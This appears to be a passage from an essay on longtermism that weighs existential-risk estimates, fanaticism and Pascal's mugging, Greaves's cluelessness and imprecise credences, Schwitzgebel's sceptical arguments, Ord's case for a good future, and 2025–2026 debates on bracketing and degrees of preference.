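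Ord's estimate of existential risk, 1 in 6 per century, is about 0.0018 a year. If the risk stayed that high forever, the longtermist option would lose in both models. His ceiling for natural risk, 1 in 2,000 per century, is about 0.000005 a year. At that rate the longtermist option would win if humanity settles space, but the risk would still be far too high for it to win otherwise.

These thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's pessimism about how much money can raise the probability of survival. If the million raised it by 10⁻¹⁰, and life on Earth came to hold a hundred times as much value as now, the steady state threshold would rise to 0.006 a year, or about 45 per cent per century, a level of risk that few people expect to last.

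Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry (2022) object that Tarsney starts to count nullifying events only after a thousand years, when a sceptic doubts that anyone can have a predictable effect even over that period. The objection has some force, because the estimate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ has to account for everything that could go wrong before 3022, but it is not necessarily fatal. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 for all ten centuries, about a fifth of any increase in this century's chance of survival would last to the end, so the million would have to raise that chance by only about 10⁻¹³.

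### Tiny probabilities

We don't know r, the rate of nullifying events, or whether humanity will settle space, so Tarsney also averages over the possibilities. He thinks we should give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to large-scale settlement and, if it happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to r being no more than one event per million years. If both hold, the million dollars does about 47 million times as much good as the public health programme. Multiplied by the one-in-a-million chance that both hold, that is still about 47 times as much.

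But the probability that the money makes this difference is then 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶, or one in 50 quintillion. Many philosophers doubt that people should give up a near-certain benefit for odds like that, and call the willingness to do so fanaticism. Friedman and colleagues compare it to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet, and handing it over maximizes expected value however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise.

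Recent replies to Thorstad have the same problem. In May 2025, Mathers (2025) was still asking how to answer him, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) answers a related paper of Thorstad's in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Thorstad quotes the blogger's general argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. If there is a 0.01 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and lowering the probability of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ still adds 10²⁸ expected lives. On this argument, dividing by a hundred to allow for Thorstad's arguments makes no practical difference.

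Thorstad replies that critics who argue this way assign a substantial probability to enormous values without giving much new argument for them. He is right that the 0.01 per cent needs support. However, his arguments show only that the case for a time of perils is weak, and a weak case can still justify a probability of 1 per cent, which would be worth 100 centuries in the table's most favourable row. To reduce the value to that of the constant-risk model, he would need to show that a short time of perils followed by lasting safety is extremely unlikely.

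The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If the probability is moderate, the only tiny number left is the effect of a million-dollar donation on extinction risk, which is tiny mainly because the donation is such a small share of what humanity could spend. Tarsney cites a rough estimate that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point. A government that spent this much would be acting on a 1 in 100 chance of preventing extinction.

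On that estimate, the case for the spending may not even depend on future people, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive, as Friedman and colleagues point out. Seven billion people with forty years left each would lose 280 billion years of life (they write 28 billion by mistake). If the catastrophe would otherwise come soon, each million dollars of the $100 billion would save about 28,000 years of life for people already born, nearly three times Tarsney's standard for public health. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today. That would be a good reason to fund it, but it would be just as good a reason if every effect washed out within a century.

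## Can we tell whether the lasting effect is a good one?

An effect can be permanent without being good. If the future would hold more misery than happiness, preventing extinction would do lasting harm, and the longer humanity survived, the greater the harm would be. Ord accepted this in his 2017 interview with Wiblin, where he said that if the expected well-being of future generations were zero or negative, there would be no point in preserving humanity for their sake.

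Suppose an action changes the probability of survival by c, and survival has an expected value of W compared with extinction. The action's expected long-run effect is c × W. Someone might doubt that this effect is good because survival might be worse than extinction, which would make W negative, or because work meant to lower the risk of extinction might raise it, which would make c negative. Astronomers who track asteroids have good reason to think that c is positive for their work, but astronomy doesn't help them estimate W.

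### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) begins with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes which children some couples conceive, and much of what those children do will matter more than the help did. The actual effects probably don't cancel out. If an action has a million further effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the total will on average be about 800 units from zero.

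Helping an old lady could lead to a dictator in the twenty-second century, but not helping her could just as plausibly do so. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness. She thinks it is harmless because such effects cancel in expectation, so we can decide based on the benefit we can foresee.

This relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle, and applying it everywhere does produce contradictions. If all we know is that somebody will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but lower if we count each colour as a separate possibility. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since medical statistics depends on one. *The Cluelessness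 Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

Greaves calls our situation complex cluelessness when we have reasons to expect better long-run effects from one action, different reasons to expect better ones from another, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world is overpopulated and that it is underpopulated. Outside funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't simply give them equal weight.

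The value of survival looks like a complex case. Growing prosperity is a reason to expect a good future, and factory farming is a reason to expect a bad one, but neither has an equal and opposite reason to cancel it out.

### Imprecise credences

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Greaves explores the idea that when the evidence does not favour one number, a rational person should hold a range of credences.

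Suppose that survival leads either to a good future worth V or to a bad one worth −V, that extinction is worth zero, and that the probability of a good future could reasonably be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. At the two ends, the expected value of survival is

0.4V − 0.6V = −0.2V and 0.8V − 0.2V = 0.6V.

Multiplying V by a million multiplies both numbers by a million and leaves the sign as uncertain as before. A vast future can therefore make up for a tiny probability of making a difference, but not for our not knowing whether the difference is good.

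A larger future can make a clear case unclear. Suppose survival brings a guaranteed benefit b to people alive today, so that the total value of survival runs from b − 0.2V to b + 0.6V. If V is less than 5b, survival is better on every credence in the range. If V is more than 5b, it is better on some and worse on others.

The result also depends on how bad the bad futures are. If they are only a tenth as bad as the good ones are good, survival is worth at least 0.4V − 0.06V = 0.34V. If they are five times as bad, survival has negative value even at a credence of 0.8. Defending survival therefore requires estimating the size of the possible harms as well as their probability.

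When the credences favor different actions, a liberal rule permits any action unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every credence, so both saving humanity and declining to save it would be permissible. A restrictive rule permits an action only if no alternative does better on any credence, so neither would be permissible. Greaves finds it more promising to say that there is no definite fact about which is permissible, since this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

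But she isn't sure that the problem is deep. People who choose a job or decide whether to have children also face conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, and most make a sensible judgement and get on with their lives. She also takes seriously the orthodox reply that a rational person must settle on one credence. In the example, a credence of 0.6 would make survival worth 0.2V, and Ord's conclusion would follow. A credence of 0.45 would make it worth −0.1V, and it is hard to say what evidence would justify choosing 0.6 over 0.45.

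*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) applies this doubt to charitable spending. It finds that if we know little enough about the future's net value, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities.

### Schwitzgebel's dolphins and nuclear war

Schwitzgebel argues that we are clueless about which actions would have good effects over a billion years or more. He supports this with two deliberately provocative arguments, one about the value of survival and one about how to achieve it.

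The dolphin argument starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that technological civilisations soon destroy themselves. Suppose humanity will almost certainly do so within 10,000 years. Earth is worth X a year with humans and other thriving species, X/100 a year with the other species alone, and X/200 a year after a human catastrophe has damaged it. If humanity destroys itself after 10,000 years, the total over a billion years is

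10⁴X + 10⁹ × X/200, or about 5 million X.

If people peacefully stop having children now, dolphins and other animals inherit a planet in decent condition, and the total is 10⁹ × X/100, or 10 million X.

These numbers leave out any chance that humanity lasts. If humanity had even a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving for the billion years, staying would be as good as leaving. Schwitzgebel anticipates this and replies that if we left, a wiser and less destructive species might evolve, perhaps from dolphins or bonobos. If its civilisation would be as valuable as ours, humanity's chance of lasting would have to be about half a percentage point higher than that species' chance for staying to be as good as leaving. He suspects we flatter ourselves if we think we are more likely to last.

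In the nuclear argument, a war has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity. If it doesn't, it frightens the survivors into taking existential risk more seriously, which lowers the risk from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent per century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then 14.0 per cent with the war (0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰), compared with 13.3 per cent without it (0.98¹⁰⁰).

Like the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, Schwitzgebel wants to set arguments of equal weight against each other so that the reader suspends judgement. He is not recommending extinction or nuclear war. He argues that anyone can invent a story about the next billion years and attach numbers to it, and that we have no good way to tell which story is right.

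We can test the stories to some extent, though. The nuclear argument works only if the survivors stay more cautious for about 5,000 years, and if the washing-out objection is right, we shouldn't expect an effect like that to last. The argument also fails if the war has more than about a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. It seems much weaker than the obvious case for avoiding nuclear war. The dolphin argument is harder to dismiss, because we have little evidence about what would evolve after us or how good its life would be.

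Even slightly uneven odds would be enough for longtermists, so Schwitzgebel suggests treating good and bad billion-year effects as exactly equally likely, or else accepting that the mathematics of decision-making breaks down here. Greaves's account weighs against exact equality, since the reasons on each side differ in kind. Schwitzgebel also concedes that if we could obliterate the Earth, we could reasonably think that doing so had a good chance of making the distant future much worse.

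### The negligibility argument

Schwitzgebel argues that even if we knew which actions were good for the distant future, their expected effect after a billion years would be negligible. An action can matter then only if a chain of causes connects it to that time, and later events might break the chain by undoing the action's effect or producing the same result anyway. If the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking in each century, the chance that it lasts for ten million centuries is less than one in 10^1,000,000.

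A 50 per cent chance of extinction is a very pessimistic estimate. But even at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, the chain would almost certainly break eventually if the risk never fell, so most of the argument depends on whether the time of perils ends.

In Schwitzgebel's more hopeful case, humanity has a 1 per cent chance of nearly eliminating existential risk and locking in good values if it survives the next 10,000 years. If it succeeds, the chance of extinction or some other break in the chain is 1 per cent per million years, so the chance that the chain lasts a billion years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

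But this case is quite good for longtermism. A civilisation with a 1 per cent risk per million years can expect to last about 100 million years. A 1 per cent chance of such a civilisation is worth a million expected years, almost all of them within the first billion. The negligibility argument therefore counts much less against caring about the next ten million years than against caring about what happens after a billion. Schwitzgebel defines his target as the latter.

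He also gives an infinite version. If our actions have any chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, their expected value is undefined, but that is as much a problem for buying bednets as for preventing extinction.

Schwitzgebel still supports work on AI risk and climate change, because it is plausibly good over the next thousand years.

### Ord's case that the future will be good

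Ord told Wiblin that human life has been good on balance for some time and has improved with prosperity. He thinks the best evidence on the other side is our treatment of animals, which has got worse. He expects this to reverse, as some kinds of environmental damage have, because hardly anyone wants to hurt animals and most people just want slightly cheaper chicken. In his view, once humane farming costs only a penny more, people will choose it or governments will ban the alternative.

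Ord doesn't know whether wild animals have good lives on balance. If they don't, he says, only a humanity with a long future could do anything about it.

Ord also argues that if we survive, we will probably have become wiser, and that a wiser civilisation is more likely to create a good future. He quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that a slightly more violent, short-sighted and selfish humanity would almost certainly have no future.

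This is some evidence for optimism, but a civilisation can be careful without being kind. Suppose that careful civilisations survive 80 per cent of the time and reckless ones 10 per cent, whether they are kind or cruel. If kindness is equally common in both groups, a civilisation's survival is evidence that it is careful, but not that it is kind. Sagan may be right that violence between people threatens survival, but mistreating chickens does not risk a war with them. A stable dictatorship might also be very good at surviving.

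Ord's other reply appeals to option value, the value of keeping a choice open. If we are unsure whether humanity's future is worth having, we can survive, learn more and decide later. Nobody could correct a mistaken extinction. Ord says we should let humanity end only if future people have very strong evidence for doing so that is "compelling to everyone".

This assumes that people in a bad future would recognise that it was bad and be able and willing to stop it. Let a be the chance that they do. If they stop it by bringing humanity to an end, the value of survival at the lowest credence in the earlier example becomes

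0.4V − 0.6(1 − a)V,

which is positive if a is more than one third. If they could turn the bad future into a good one, a chance of more than one sixth would be enough.

Those numbers are not demanding for a society that is free to argue and change its mind, but they may be far too high for the futures that matter most here. The victims of a permanent dystopia have no power to end it, and animals cannot take part in the debate. People who benefit from a cruel system may never find the evidence against it compelling, and Ord's condition would give each of them a veto. His own irreversibility argument adds to the problem, because humanity can survive and then become locked into a state in which it can no longer learn. Option value is a strong reason not to end humanity deliberately while we are still learning, but it cannot show that the very long-run future is good.

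Ord gives reasons for preserving humanity that don't depend on future well-being: the achievements still to come, our part in a partnership between generations, the virtue of prudence, and the possibility that we are the only intelligent life in the universe. These could justify preventing extinction even for someone clueless about W, although future achievements might be as hard to predict as future happiness.

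### Recent work on cluelessness

In the forum post *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) extends the problem to every choice we make on impartial grounds. He argues that to prefer an action for its total consequences, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add them all up, would prefer it too. But we haven't thought of many of the possible consequences, and we understand others only vaguely. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds, though honesty and compassion can still guide us.

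One reply is that the unknown effects cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly, and that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. A second reply is that our intuitions need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni thinks we have no direct evidence that they are, since nobody has ever checked a judgement about total consequences against the outcome. He says the problem is less severe for ordinary decisions, because in everyday life we understand much better how things work and have a record of success.

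In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose setting aside, or "bracketing", the effects we are clueless about. In their example, a donor can save a child from malaria, worth 10, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability of running out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish but, because of population growth, could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor saves the child. Granting the wish is then worth 6, while saving the child is worth anything from −60 to 15. If the donor brackets future generations, saving the child is better because it is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1.

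Bracketing restores the common-sense view of bednets, but it doesn't help longtermism. Kollin and colleagues conclude that it favours near-term work. It could still support preventing extinction for the sake of people alive today, but the permanence of extinction would then be irrelevant.

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the judges gave prizes to three but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had written *Bracketing Cluelessness* with him.

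Elliott Thornley's winning essay shows that even someone with imprecise credences can rule some actions out. Suppose one action is worth between −0.2V and 0.6V, depending on the credences, another has the opposite effects, and a wasteful one is worth −0.1V on every credence. Neither uncertain action beats the wasteful one on every credence, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because it is worth zero on every credence, so the wasteful action can be ruled out. This limits cluelessness, but it doesn't settle which of the uncertain actions to prefer, which for Ord is the choice between survival and extinction.

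Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, offers Ord more. He objects that under the liberal rule a single credence that favors the other option can eliminate a clear preference, and he proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the earlier example, survival has a midpoint of 0.2V and a half-width of 0.4V, and extinction is worth exactly zero, so survival scores 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that survival was at least as good on every credence. V cancels out, so the size of the future still makes no difference. One judge objected that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. If the lowest reasonable credence in a good future were 0.2 instead of 0.4, survival's value would range from −0.6V to 0.6V, and its score would be zero.
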